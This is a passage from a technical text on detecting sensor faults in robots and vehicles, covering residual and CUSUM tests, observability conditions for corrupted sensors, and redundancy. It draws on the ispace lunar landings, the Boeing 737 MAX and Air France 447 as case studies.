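To judge a plausible reading, a monitor needs to know which reading to expect. A Kalman filter supplies this as a by-product, so the monitor can test the residual r, the reading minus its predicted value, which engineers also call the innovation. Healthy residuals are not zero, because the prediction and the sensor both have errors. If those errors are unrelated, their variances add up, so the expected variance of the residual is:

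S = σ₁² + σ₂²

Here σ₁² is the variance of the prediction and σ₂² is the variance of the reading. The ratio r²/S compares the residual with the spread implied by the filter's model. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, r²/S follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A threshold of 6.63 then gives false alarms on 1% of healthy readings. If a sensor delivers several numbers, r becomes a vector and S a matrix, and the threshold for the same false-alarm rate rises (to 9.21 for two numbers).

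For the slipped bracket, S is 4 + 1 = 5 cm², and the residual of 3 cm gives r²/S = 1.8. A healthy camera gives a larger value 18% of the time, so the test misses the fault. The residual only shrinks afterwards.

The test is more useful for detecting the frozen image. With S at about 4.8 cm², the residuals of 5 and 6 cm from the first two pushes after the freeze give ratios of 5.2 and 7.6, and the second ratio exceeds the threshold. If the arm pauses after the first push, the test will probably not raise an alarm.

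Drone software routinely tests sensor readings against predictions. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, describes a test ratio that the software logs for each sensor. The filter rejects a reading when its ratio is above 1. With good sensors, the ratio is typically below 0.3 in flight.

The test can be used to reject a reading or to raise an alarm, and these uses should have different thresholds. If a reading is wrongly rejected, the filter misses one correction, while a false alarm may stop the robot in the middle of a task.

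### The price of a threshold

At 30 readings a second, a false alarm on 1% of readings means 18 false alarms a minute, too many for the monitor to be usable. An hour contains 108,000 readings, so limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 108,000. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses the inverse of this rate, the average run length, which is the mean number of readings until a false alarm.

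To limit false alarms to one an hour, the threshold on r²/S has to rise from 6.63 to about 19.7. The residual must then reach 4.4 standard deviations instead of 2.6 to trigger an alarm, so the monitor misses more faults. If a fault shifts a single residual by three standard deviations, the monitor has a 66% chance of detecting it with the lower threshold and an 8% chance with the higher one.

These figures also depend on S being right. If the residuals spread 1.5 times as widely as the filter's model implies, a threshold set for one false alarm an hour produces about 340 an hour. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026), which applies the method, therefore treats normally distributed errors as a design assumption. It suggests taking the variances from sensor specifications and fault-free recordings, then refining them until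 the predicted spread of the residuals matches the actual spread.

### A drift that single readings do not reveal

Suppose a filter tracks the position of a stationary object ten times a second with a constant gain of 0.2, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 10 mm. The sensor then starts to drift by 0.5 mm per reading. Each correction moves the estimate by 0.2 times the residual, so the average residual grows until the corrections keep pace with the drift:

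mean residual = drift per reading / gain = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 mm

The gap between the sensor's reading and the estimate grows to about 2 mm, mostly within the first second, and then stays there as the estimate follows the sensor. After a minute, or 600 readings, the sensor is off by 30 cm and the estimate by almost as much.

The drift has little effect on a test of single readings, because 2.5 mm is small compared with a spread of 10 mm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would raise about 6 alarms in that minute without the drift and 7.4 with it. At one false alarm an hour, the drift raises the chance of any alarm during the minute only from 1.7% to 2.7%.

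The filter reacts weakly because an extra half millimetre is well within the movement that its model allows. With these numbers, a gain of 0.2 is the right choice for an object that wanders at random by about 2 mm between readings. An object that really moved at 5 mm per second would also produce the same residuals.

### Adding up small residuals

Random residuals mostly cancel out over time, whereas 2.5 mm in the same direction at every step adds up. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, makes use of this. It keeps a running sum for each direction:

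g⁺ = max(0, previous g⁺ + r − κ)

g⁻ = max(0, previous g⁻ − r − κ)

The monitor raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) uses a two-sided test of this kind to check a vehicle's navigation. The allowance κ keeps the sums near zero while nothing is wrong. A common choice for κ is half the shift that the monitor should detect, here 1.25 mm.

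Without a fault, an average reading then lowers the sum by 1.25 mm, so the sum keeps returning to zero. With the drift, an average reading adds 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 mm. If the threshold h is 300 mm, the alarm comes after about 240 readings, or 24 seconds, when the estimate is 12 cm off. For normally distributed errors, this threshold gives about one false alarm an hour. If h is halved to 150 mm, the alarm comes after 12 seconds, when the estimate is 6 cm off, but there is a false alarm about every 80 seconds.

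The false-alarm rates here come from a standard approximation, because no simple exact formula links them to h. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a numerical procedure that approximates the running sum with a Markov chain, a process that moves between a limited number of values with known probabilities.

A monitor can also average the residuals over a window, as the cable study does. With M readings in the window and an average residual of r̄, the test value is:

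T = M r̄² / S

In the example, 200 readings give T = 200 × 2.5² / 100 = 12.5, above the 1% threshold of 6.63. The window must be long enough to detect the drift, so this test also takes about 20 seconds.

Squaring before averaging makes a slow drift harder to detect, because squaring discards the sign of r. In the example, the drift raises the average of r²/S only from 1 to 1.06. It would take about 4,600 readings, nearly eight minutes, for that change to exceed three standard deviations, and by then the estimate would be more than 2 metres off. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) recommends a moving average of r²/S for finding slow drifts and systematic biases, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends it for slow degradation, but it works only if the sensor becomes noisier or drifts fast.

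The same weakness may have affected a test on a simulated power grid. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) fed a slowly growing error into the grid's frequency readings. The paper's method, which fits a statistical model to the data, detected the error sooner than a Kalman residual test or a CUSUM. However, that CUSUM added up squared residuals.

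CUSUM can also miss some faults. If the sensor in the example suddenly slips by 30 mm and stays there, the first residual is about 30 mm, but each one after that is a fifth smaller than the last. The sum peaks at about 126 mm on average, less than half the threshold. A test on single readings is more likely to catch this slip, so it makes sense to run both tests and allow for the false alarms of both. CUSUM can similarly miss a drift that stops before the sum reaches the threshold.

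### Residuals from observers and parity equations

A Kalman filter's gain minimizes the estimation error for a working sensor, so the filter's estimate follows a sensor that drifts. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) shows that the filter's residual is therefore not always the best one for finding faults, judged by the rates of detected faults and false alarms.

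The filter is a kind of observer, a model that runs alongside the robot and corrects itself with each reading. An engineer can run a second observer just for monitoring and choose its gain to make faults visible. With a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the mean residual from the drift in the example would settle at 10 mm instead of 2.5 mm. The lower gain also makes the estimate respond more slowly, so errors caused by real movement last longer. The second observer therefore needs a good model of how the object moves.

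A parity equation needs no running estimate. It combines readings in such a way that the unknown state cancels out and the result should be zero apart from noise. While the gripper holds the cup firmly, for example, the cup and the hand move together:

(change in the cup's position by camera) − (change in the hand's position by encoders) = 0

If the camera drifts, the mismatch between the two sides of this equation grows with the length of the comparison period, and no filter adapts to the drift in the meantime. The equation cannot reveal a constant bias, because the bias cancels out along with the state. Comparing the positions themselves would reveal the bias, but only if the software knows where the cup sits in the hand.

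### A correct reading rejected: ispace in 2023

All these tests measure how far a reading differs from a prediction. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because the software treated a correct altitude reading as faulty and relied on its own wrong estimate.

The lander computed its altitude from an inertial unit, the kind of motion sensor that Ingenuity used, and from a laser range finder, which measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two had converged until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the measured altitude rose by 3 km. According to ispace (2023), the gap between the two was larger than expected, so the software classified the range finder as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, and its computed altitude reached zero while it was still about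 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until the fuel ran out, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second.

The software rejected the readings because ispace had designed it to ignore such readings as protection against a broken range finder, according to Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer. The error was in the predicted height above ground. An inertial unit measures only the lander's own motion, so that prediction also requires knowledge of the terrain along the route. ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021. The previous site was a plain, and the simulations did not adequately cover the terrain around the crater. In *Moon Monday #129*, Mehta dates the final choice of site to just a month before the launch in December 2022.

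A better threshold would not have helped, because a 3 km residual fails any reasonable test. The residual is the same size whether the reading is 3 km too high or the prediction is 3 km too low, so it does not show which one is wrong. Drone filters also assume in advance that the reading is wrong. According to *Things after EKF2 innovations fail*, a discussion on the forum of the open-source autopilot PX4, the filter rejects the satellite position when it disagrees with the inertial data.

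Further evidence can show whether the reading or the prediction is wrong, sometimes without another sensor. Once the lander was over the crater floor, a working range finder should have shown the altitude falling at about the rate the inertial unit implied, which would be unlikely with a broken one. A check could have used this by comparing changes in altitude as well as absolute values. A computed altitude of zero with no touchdown is also direct evidence that the computed altitude is wrong. But engineers have to think of such checks before the flight, and a team that foresaw a 3 km step in the terrain would probably have corrected the prediction instead.

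### Readmitting a rejected sensor

A more general remedy is to avoid rejecting a sensor permanently. A Kalman filter treats a rejected reading as a missing one, so S grows with each rejection and the range of acceptable residuals widens. A reply in *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, another PX4 forum thread, says this is how EKF2 comes to accept valid satellite data again.

Suppose the arm is pushing the cup as before when the camera's readings suddenly jump by 10 cm. At the 1% threshold, the filter first accepts residuals up to 5.6 cm. The limit rises after each rejection, to 7.2, 8.5, 9.6 and then 10.6 cm, so the filter rejects four readings and accepts the fifth. By then its gain is 0.94, so the estimate jumps by 9.4 cm. The new estimate is nearly right if someone moved the cup, but wrong by almost 10 cm if the bracket slipped.

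ArduPilot's filter also has a time limit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, if the satellite position disagrees with the prediction for long enough, usually about seven seconds, the software resets its position and velocity to the satellite values. Users can also set the position uncertainty at which a reset happens. A larger value lets the filter ignore larger satellite errors, but errors from the inertial sensors and the compass can then move the estimate further from the true position before the reset. Another setting clips large residuals instead of rejecting them, which limits how much a suspicious reading can change the estimate. This prevents a complete loss of navigation when poor data would otherwise cause constant rejection, but it makes the filter more susceptible to satellite errors.

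Resets can themselves be dangerous. In *EKF mg hgt timeout*, a PX4 user reports that a drone suddenly shot up to the ceiling after a warning that the filter had reset its height to the range finder's value. Another user with the same problem suspected that the filter had rejected the range finder for five seconds and then adopted its current reading. Even if that guess is wrong, the method carries this risk, because a reset corrects in one step a disagreement that built up over seconds, and the controller reacts to the sudden change. A similar reset would probably have saved ispace's lander, but if the range finder had really been broken, the lander would have relied on a faulty sensor to land.

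*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes two gentler responses. The filter can raise the assumed variance of a sensor whose recent residuals are too large, which reduces its weight. This also raises S, so the test becomes less sensitive to that sensor, and a correct sensor loses influence just as a faulty one does. Alternatively, the filter can estimate the suspected bias as another unknown, but this requires other information about the true value. For example, with a single camera and a cup that may move, a 3 cm bias and a 3 cm movement give the same readings.

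Correcting predictions for a learned bias can also hide a real fault. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) adjusts its predictions when normal behaviour shifts, using the average of recent residuals as the new baseline. If those residuals come from a period with a fault, the adjustment can mask it. The method therefore includes a time lag to keep such periods out of the average, which makes the adjustment slower.

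### Valid readings that came too late: ispace in 2025

ispace's second lander, RESILIENCE, crashed on 6 June 2025, again for lack of a usable altitude. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software fixes from the first mission had worked. This time the range finder was at fault.

ispace's slides, *Mission 2 “SMBC x HAKUTO-R VENTURE MOON” 技術要因分析の報告会* (2025), reconstruct the descent. The plan required valid range-finder readings by an altitude of 3 km, but the first one came at 893 m, about 35 seconds later. The lander then braked hard, but at about 650 m it was still falling at 66 metres per second instead of the planned 44. Stopping within the remaining distance of about 650 m takes an average deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared from the higher speed, compared with 1.5 from the planned one. The last data came from an altitude of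 192 m, when the lander was falling at 42 metres per second.

A residual test cannot work without valid readings. A deadline for the next valid reading, the simplest check from the start of this section, could have raised an alarm at 3 km, but the alarm alone would not have given the lander its altitude. The lander carried two laser range finders, but ispace states that they gave the same results, so comparing them would have shown no discrepancy. It also had no visual sensor for measuring its distance from the ground, according to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*.

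The 3 km figure was partly an extrapolation. In field tests with a stationary range finder, ispace had measured distances of up to 7.5 km on ground as reflective as it expected at the landing site. It had tested the device in motion only to 1.5 km, at 55 metres per second, whereas the lander would be travelling at 70 to 200 metres per second between 10 and 3 km. ispace considered tests from aircraft but could not draw up a practical plan. The manufacturer estimated that high speed would reduce the range by at most 30%. ispace doubled this to 60% to be safe, which reduced the 7.5 km range to 3 km.

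That calculation did not combine high speed with unusually dark ground. On a dark slope of Mount Fuji, the device had a range of only 3.0 km while stationary. The same 60% loss would reduce that range to 1.2 km, not far from the 893 m at which valid readings began. This does not establish the cause, and ispace considers four explanations possible: lower reflectivity than expected, a shallower beam angle with a weaker laser than on the first mission, poor performance at speed, and radiation damage during the flight.

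The range finder was also a new model, because the supplier had discontinued the old one. Mehta (2025), in *Moon Monday #228*, argues that ispace might have noticed the problem by testing the range finder in lunar orbit, as India did with the sensor on its successful Chandrayaan-3 lander. Mehta calls this speculation. RESILIENCE began its descent from about 100 km, but the manufacturer had specified the range finder for only 14 km, so a test would have required a lower orbit, which may have been impractical or too risky.

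ispace (2025) estimated that better landing sensors and more testing would add up to 1.5 billion yen, about 10 million dollars, to the cost of its next two missions. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations from outside experts, including better design and validation of fault detection, and more resources for testing. The next lander passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and is due to launch in 2028, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

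The experts also recommended terrain-relative navigation, which ispace plans to install. It locates the lander by matching camera images to a map of the surface. It could have provided the missing information about the crater in 2023, and a position that did not depend on the laser's reflection in 2025. The system needs an accurate map and enough light on the ground to make the terrain recognizable in the images.

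## How many independent channels are needed, and which faults stay invisible

ispace's first lander had two values for its altitude, one from the range finder and one from the inertial unit. Two values are enough to show that something is wrong, but it takes a third to show which one. The number of channels a robot needs therefore depends on whether it only has to notice a fault or has to keep working with the correct value.

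### Counting sensors that measure the same quantity

Suppose several sensors measure the cup's position without random error, and up to f of them may be faulty in any way. With f + 1 sensors, at least one works. If all the readings agree, they match the working sensor's and are correct, so any wrong reading causes a disagreement. With only f sensors, all of them could be wrong by the same 3 cm, and their readings would still agree.

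If up to f sensors can be faulty, finding the correct value takes 2f + 1 sensors. At least f + 1 of them then work and agree with each other, while at most f can agree on a wrong value. With 2f sensors, the readings could split evenly between the correct value and a wrong one. It takes two sensors to notice one faulty sensor and three to correct it. For two faulty sensors, it takes three to notice the fault and five to correct it.

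The vote is reliable only if no more than the assumed f channels are faulty. If three cameras give 48, 48 and 45 cm because two of them share a wrong calibration file, the majority is wrong and the robot discards its only correct reading.

Real readings never agree exactly, so the monitor has to allow some difference. If each of two cameras has a random error of 1 cm, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 cm, and a limit of 3.6 cm gives false alarms on 1% of comparisons. A 3 cm bias in one camera then triggers an alarm in only about a third of comparisons. But the offset it causes between the cameras does not fade over time, as it would in the residual of a Kalman filter. Averaging 30 comparisons reduces the random part to about 0.26 cm, which makes the bias easy to detect.

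### One sensor in control: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a flight-control function called MCAS used only one at a time. At high angles of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's large engines, mounted high and far forward, would otherwise have made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres.

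According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), false data from a single sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Each time the pilots used and released the electric trim switch, MCAS reset. If the false reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later by a fixed amount, regardless of how far the stabilizer had already moved. Eventually the pilots could not compensate with the elevator alone. Indonesia's investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

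The aircraft had the second sensor that the counting rule requires, but many had no working comparison of the two sensors. Boeing intended a disagreement alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

The revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows only one activation for each episode of high angle of attack and limits the stabilizer's movement so that the pilots keep enough control through the column. The comparison does not show which sensor is right, but pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. ispace's lander, by contrast, could not land without an altitude estimate. Two channels may be enough for a function that a robot can safely give up, but a function it must keep needs at least three, or some other evidence that shows which channel is right.

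### Sensors that measure different things

Most robots combine sensors that measure different but related quantities, such as position and speed. The number of independent channels needed then depends on what can be worked out from the readings over time.

Consider a cart that moves along a straight rail at constant speed. Its state consists of two numbers, the position p and the speed v, which change every second as follows:

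next p = p + v

next v = v

Suppose a cart moves at a constant speed, and its state consists of its position and speed. If a position sensor reads 10 cm and then 12 cm one second later, the cart started at 10 cm and is moving at 2 cm per second. A speed sensor would read 2 cm per second whether the cart started at 10 cm or at 50 cm. A state is observable if no other starting state would produce the same series of readings, so the cart's state is observable with the position sensor but not with the speed sensor.

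The usual test for observability is to write each reading as a combination of the starting position p and speed v, with the coefficients as a row. The state is observable when the number of independent rows, called the rank, equals the number of unknowns, which is two here. Two position readings are enough because the first is p and the second is p + v, which gives the independent rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Every speed reading gives the same row, (0, 1), so the rank stays at one however many are taken.

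Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, generalize this test from the case with no corrupted sensors to sensors with arbitrary errors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, state the extended condition in terms of observability. Software can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the state stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

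Suppose two different states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that a different group of s sensors is wrong. The sensors outside both groups must then fit both states, so the state is not observable without those 2s sensors. Conversely, if only some 2s sensors distinguish two states, half of them can fit one state and half the other, as in a tied vote, and the readings don't show which half is right.

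Detecting corruption in s sensors is easier, because the state only has to stay observable after any s sensors are removed. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) prove more generally, in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, that corruption of k components can escape identification exactly when some corruption of at most 2k components can escape detection.

For the cart, the conditions give these answers for one arbitrarily corrupted sensor:

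| Sensors on the cart | Can software always notice it? | Can software always correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| One position | No | No |
| One position, two speed | No | No |
| Two position | Yes | No |
| Two position, one speed | Yes | No |
| Three position | Yes | Yes |

Speed sensors do not improve any of these answers, because their readings do not depend on where the cart is. They can still help when the corruption is less than the worst case. For example, if one of two position sensors freezes while the cart is moving, a speed sensor shows which one froze. If the two differ by a constant 3 cm, however, a speed sensor cannot show which one is right.

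Fawzi and colleagues also prove that, for almost all linear systems, software can correct faults in just under half the sensors, or four out of ten. The cup-grasping arm has ten sensors but is an exception. "Almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary coefficients, in which practically every sensor responds to every part of the state. Before contact, only the arm's two cameras respond to the cup's position, so the software can detect a fault in one camera but can't correct it.

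Checking the condition means testing every combination of removed sensors, which soon becomes impractical for a large industrial plant. A small robot with ten sensors and one possible fault has only 45 pairs to remove, so its designers can check them all.

*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends this kind of observability to nonlinear systems, which include most robots. The condition guarantees exact recovery only when there is no random noise (*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, 2015). With noise, a small fault can stay within the normal scatter, so the counts are minimum requirements.

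### Five satellites to detect a fault, six to identify it

Satellite navigation uses the same arithmetic with more unknowns. A receiver must solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), and each satellite supplies one equation, so the receiver needs four satellites to find its position. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a fifth satellite may allow the receiver to detect a large error and a sixth may allow it to identify the faulty satellite.

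With five satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and compute a position from the other four. Any four signals fit some position, so if one satellite is wrong, the five positions differ but the receiver can't tell which is correct. With six satellites, each group of five can be checked for consistency, and only the group without the faulty satellite passes. In general, if any n sensors determine the state, n + f are enough to notice f faults and n + 2f to correct them. When all the sensors measure the same quantity, n is 1, so f + 1 are enough to notice f faults and 2f + 1 to correct them.

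A barometric altimeter can replace the fifth satellite. Receivers can also combine several satellite systems. According to *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, a single system provides about five to ten signals at a time, and several together provide 25 to 35. More signals improve the check but also make it more likely that at least one satellite is faulty.

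### When channels fail together

None of these rules determines how large f should be. If channels fail independently, simultaneous failures are rare. Suppose each channel fails in one mission out of 1,000. Two independent channels then fail together in one mission out of a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both:

double failures from a shared cause = 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 50 per million missions

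double failures by coincidence = (0.95 × 1/1,000)² = 0.9 per million missions

Both channels now fail in 50.9 missions per million, about 51 times as often as independent channels would.

A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, lowering the chance of losing all the channels only from 50.9 to 50.0 per million. If the channels were independent, adding a third would lower that chance from one in a million to one in a billion. Keeping two channels but halving the shared part of failures to 2.5% would lower the chance from 50.9 to 26 per million.

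The 5% is only an illustration, and the real share is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that double failures occur in fewer than 50 missions per million, a team would need about 60,000 missions without one. Looking for shared causes directly is more practical. Engineers can list everything the channels have in common, including the weather and the technician who services them. They can then deliberately produce each disturbance and record which channels fail.

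Errors in ordinary operation provide some further evidence of whether channels are independent. Averaging the readings of two equally good cameras halves the error variance only if their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter. But two cameras whose errors are uncorrelated on a clear day can still both fail in fog.

### Three airspeed probes and one cloud: Air France 447

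On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It had three airspeed probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigation authority, each probe supplied its own computer and had its own heating controller. But all three probes were exposed to the same weather.

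The flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed deviated too far from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two differed too much, the computers rejected both and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. This design can compensate for one faulty probe.

All three speed readings fell within about four seconds, probably because ice crystals collected in the probes faster than the heaters could remove them. The computers detected the inconsistency, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots took over, but their inputs made the aircraft climb and then stall. In a simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds without those inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left and its pitch and altitude changed little. The two main speed readings were valid again about 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, several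 seconds before the aircraft stalled.

The icing also affected a warning that relied mainly on other sensors. The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a limit that depends on the measured speed. While all three measured speeds were far too low, the limit rose to about 10 degrees, well above the measured angle. BEA concludes that this probably silenced the warning for several seconds when it should have sounded.

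Thirteen similar events on other flights show a further weakness of voting. In seven of them, an autopilot was back in use before the event ended. In two of those seven, two speeds agreed but were both wrong. Accepting any two matching speeds works when one probe is faulty, but two iced probes can give similar low values and outvote a third that works.

### A physical model in place of a sensor

Other data can reveal an airspeed error even when all the probes agree. Analytical redundancy means calculating a quantity from a physical model and other measurements, either to check a sensor or to replace one.

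The A330's computers calculate the wind from the difference between ground speed, which comes from inertial sensors, and airspeed. In BEA's example, an A330 is cruising into a 30-knot headwind. If ice makes the measured Mach number fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the calculated airspeed drops from 461 to 182 knots and the headwind appears to become a 249-knot tailwind. BEA describes this as a side effect of icing, but a monitor could use it as a test, because the real wind does not change by 279 knots in a few seconds. The test assumes that the wind changes slowly, so a small or slowly growing airspeed error would look like a change in the wind.

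A model can also replace the lost reading. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed contains tables of pitch angles and thrust settings that keep the aircraft in level flight. BEA found no sign that any of the crews in the 13 similar events had applied the procedure.

Once the cup-grasping arm holds the cup, it also has a model-based estimate of the cup's position. The encoders give the hand's position, and the software can calculate the cup's position from that if it has a record of how the cup sits in the hand. Correcting one fault requires three independent channels, but this estimate and the two cameras don't provide them, because the wrist camera's estimate also depends on the encoders. If the shoulder encoder is faulty, the two wrong estimates agree and outvote the scene camera, which is right.

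### Faults that no monitor can detect

Some faults produce exactly the same readings as a possible fault-free run of the system. Pasqualetti and colleagues call such corruption undetectable. A monitor cannot raise an alarm for the fault without also raising one for the fault-free run, however much computing power or training data it has.

The simplest case is a constant bias in the only position sensor, present from the start. Take a cart that moves by the commanded distance at each step. Let pₜ be its true position at step t, uₜ the commanded movement and b the bias:

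pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + uₜ

reading = pₜ + b

Now imagine a second cart with a perfect sensor. It starts at q₀ = p₀ + b and receives the same commands. If it is ahead by b at one step, it is also ahead by b at the next:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + uₜ = (pₜ + b) + uₜ = pₜ₊₁ + b

The second cart's sensor gives its true position, qₜ = pₜ + b, which is also the first cart's reading. The commands and readings are therefore the same for both carts at every step, so a monitor that uses only these data must produce the same output for both. If it raises no alarm, it misses the first cart's bias, and if it raises an alarm, the alarm is false for the healthy second cart.

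Random errors do not change the result, because the same errors can occur on both carts. A speed sensor doesn't help either, since both carts move at the same speed. But the proof requires that the monitor have no other information about the cart's location. If the cart touched a wall known to be at 100 cm, a sensor with a bias of 3 cm would read 103 cm and reveal the error.

The proof also requires the bias to be present from the start. A bias that begins during the run makes the readings jump, and a residual test may catch the jump. If the cart's speed is unknown, an error that grows steadily from the first reading can be just as hard to detect as a constant one, because it looks like a slightly faster cart. A speed sensor would reveal this error.

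Pasqualetti and colleagues give a general condition for linear systems. In its ordinary form, the state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu and the sensors give Cx + Du. Here u contains the fault signals, B describes how they affect the motion, and D describes how they affect the readings. An undetectable fault exists exactly when there are a number s, a nonzero state x and a fault g that satisfy both equations:

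(sI − A)x − Bg = 0

Cx + Dg = 0

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The first equation means that, under the fault, the system's state can change by x, with that change growing or shrinking at the rate s. The second means that the fault cancels the effect of that change on every reading.

For the constant bias, s is 0, x is a 1 cm shift in position and g is a sensor error of −1 cm. The first equation holds because a cart can stand 1 cm further along without any other change. The second holds because the shift and the sensor error add up to zero. A second, healthy position sensor would make the bias detectable, because the shift would change that sensor's reading by 1 cm and nothing would cancel the change.

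The theorems come from research on deliberate attacks and cover the worst possible corruption. Most accidental faults will not imitate a healthy run exactly, but a constant bias can, and a wrong number in a calibration file is enough to cause one. The replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had this kind of fault. The FAA quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair without anyone noticing.

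### Making an invisible fault visible

To detect such a fault, a monitor needs information that would differ between the faulty robot and its healthy counterpart. A second sensor provides this most directly, and one of a different kind is less likely to share the first one's weaknesses. For example, a laser range finder still works in the dark, where two cameras would both fail. But it adds cost, weight and power use, must be aligned with the camera, and brings its own faults and false alarms. The dispute over cars that drive with cameras alone is partly about whether the benefit justifies these drawbacks.

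A known landmark is often cheaper than another sensor. Suppose someone glues a marker to the table 20 cm from the left edge. If the scene camera places the marker at 23 cm, the camera has a bias of 3 cm. The check works only while the marker is in view and in its original place. The marker's position must also come from another source, such as a tape measure. If the biased camera had measured it, both readings would have the same error and the check would miss the bias.

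Before each 737 MAX returned to service, its operator had to test the angle-of-attack sensors with a fixture that holds the sensor's vane in a known position. Such a test can detect only faults that are present when someone performs it, and only if that person does it properly. The test that Boeing already prescribed for installing a sensor would have revealed the miscalibration on the Lion Air aircraft, but the investigators could not establish that anyone had done it correctly.

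When a robot is known to be at rest, its software can check some sensors without extra equipment. The speed and rotation sensors should read zero, so any other average is a bias that the software can subtract. Even a small bias matters, since an error of 1 cm per second adds up to 36 metres in an hour. But the robot has to be truly at rest. If a delivery robot calibrates itself in a moving lift, its software may treat the lift's motion as a bias and subtract it from later readings. This check also can't detect a constant position bias, and flying drones and balancing robots can rarely use it while they are working.

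A robot can also make a deliberate test movement and check how the readings respond. If the arm moves its wrist by 2 cm and the wrist camera's image does not change, the image is frozen. The same movement cannot reveal a constant bias in the scene camera. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals have this limit in linear systems generally. The readings are the sum of the response to the test and the effect of the fault, so the test changes the readings of the faulty system and its healthy double by the same amount. A test can reveal frozen or replayed data because they lack the response to it.

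The theorem does not cover movements that change how the sensor is positioned relative to what it measures. Suppose the wrist camera sits 3 cm to one side of the position recorded in the software, so that a cup at 45 cm appears at 48 cm. After the wrist makes a half turn about a vertical axis, the offset points the other way and the cup appears at 42 cm. The midpoint, 45 cm, is the correct position, and half the difference, 3 cm, is the mounting error. This works only if the encoders are accurate and the cup stays still. The method does not work for the scene camera because its stand is fixed.

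Test movements take time, and the robot has to make them while its view of the surroundings is in doubt. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, arms acting on frozen images often displaced objects and pressed hard against them. A short, slow movement back along the path the arm has just taken carries less risk, if the arm can make it without relying on the suspect camera. The arm can still hit a person who has reached into that path since it passed.

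## Sensors that work but cannot see

A camera can pass every workshop test and still be of little use in fog. Its images arrive on time, no two are identical and its calibration is correct, so a fault check finds nothing wrong. But the light reaching the lens carries too little information about what lies ahead.

When fog limits what a camera can see, repairing or replacing the camera doesn't help. Adding a second camera beside it doesn't help either, because the same fog affects both (a common-cause failure). The problem also goes away when the fog clears, so an inspection after an accident may find nothing wrong with the camera.

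Carmakers treat the two problems under separate standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation. Such a shortcoming, called a functional insufficiency, can be in performance, as when a camera cannot pick out a car in fog, or in specification, as when nobody has defined what the car should do in fog. It leads to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, which in these examples is the fog. Developers who follow the standard try to reduce the risk from dangerous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't.

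In degradation detection, a system recognizes that its sensors can no longer see well enough for the task. This is difficult because the software can report that there is no car both when the road is empty and when fog hides a car.

### Ingenuity's last flight

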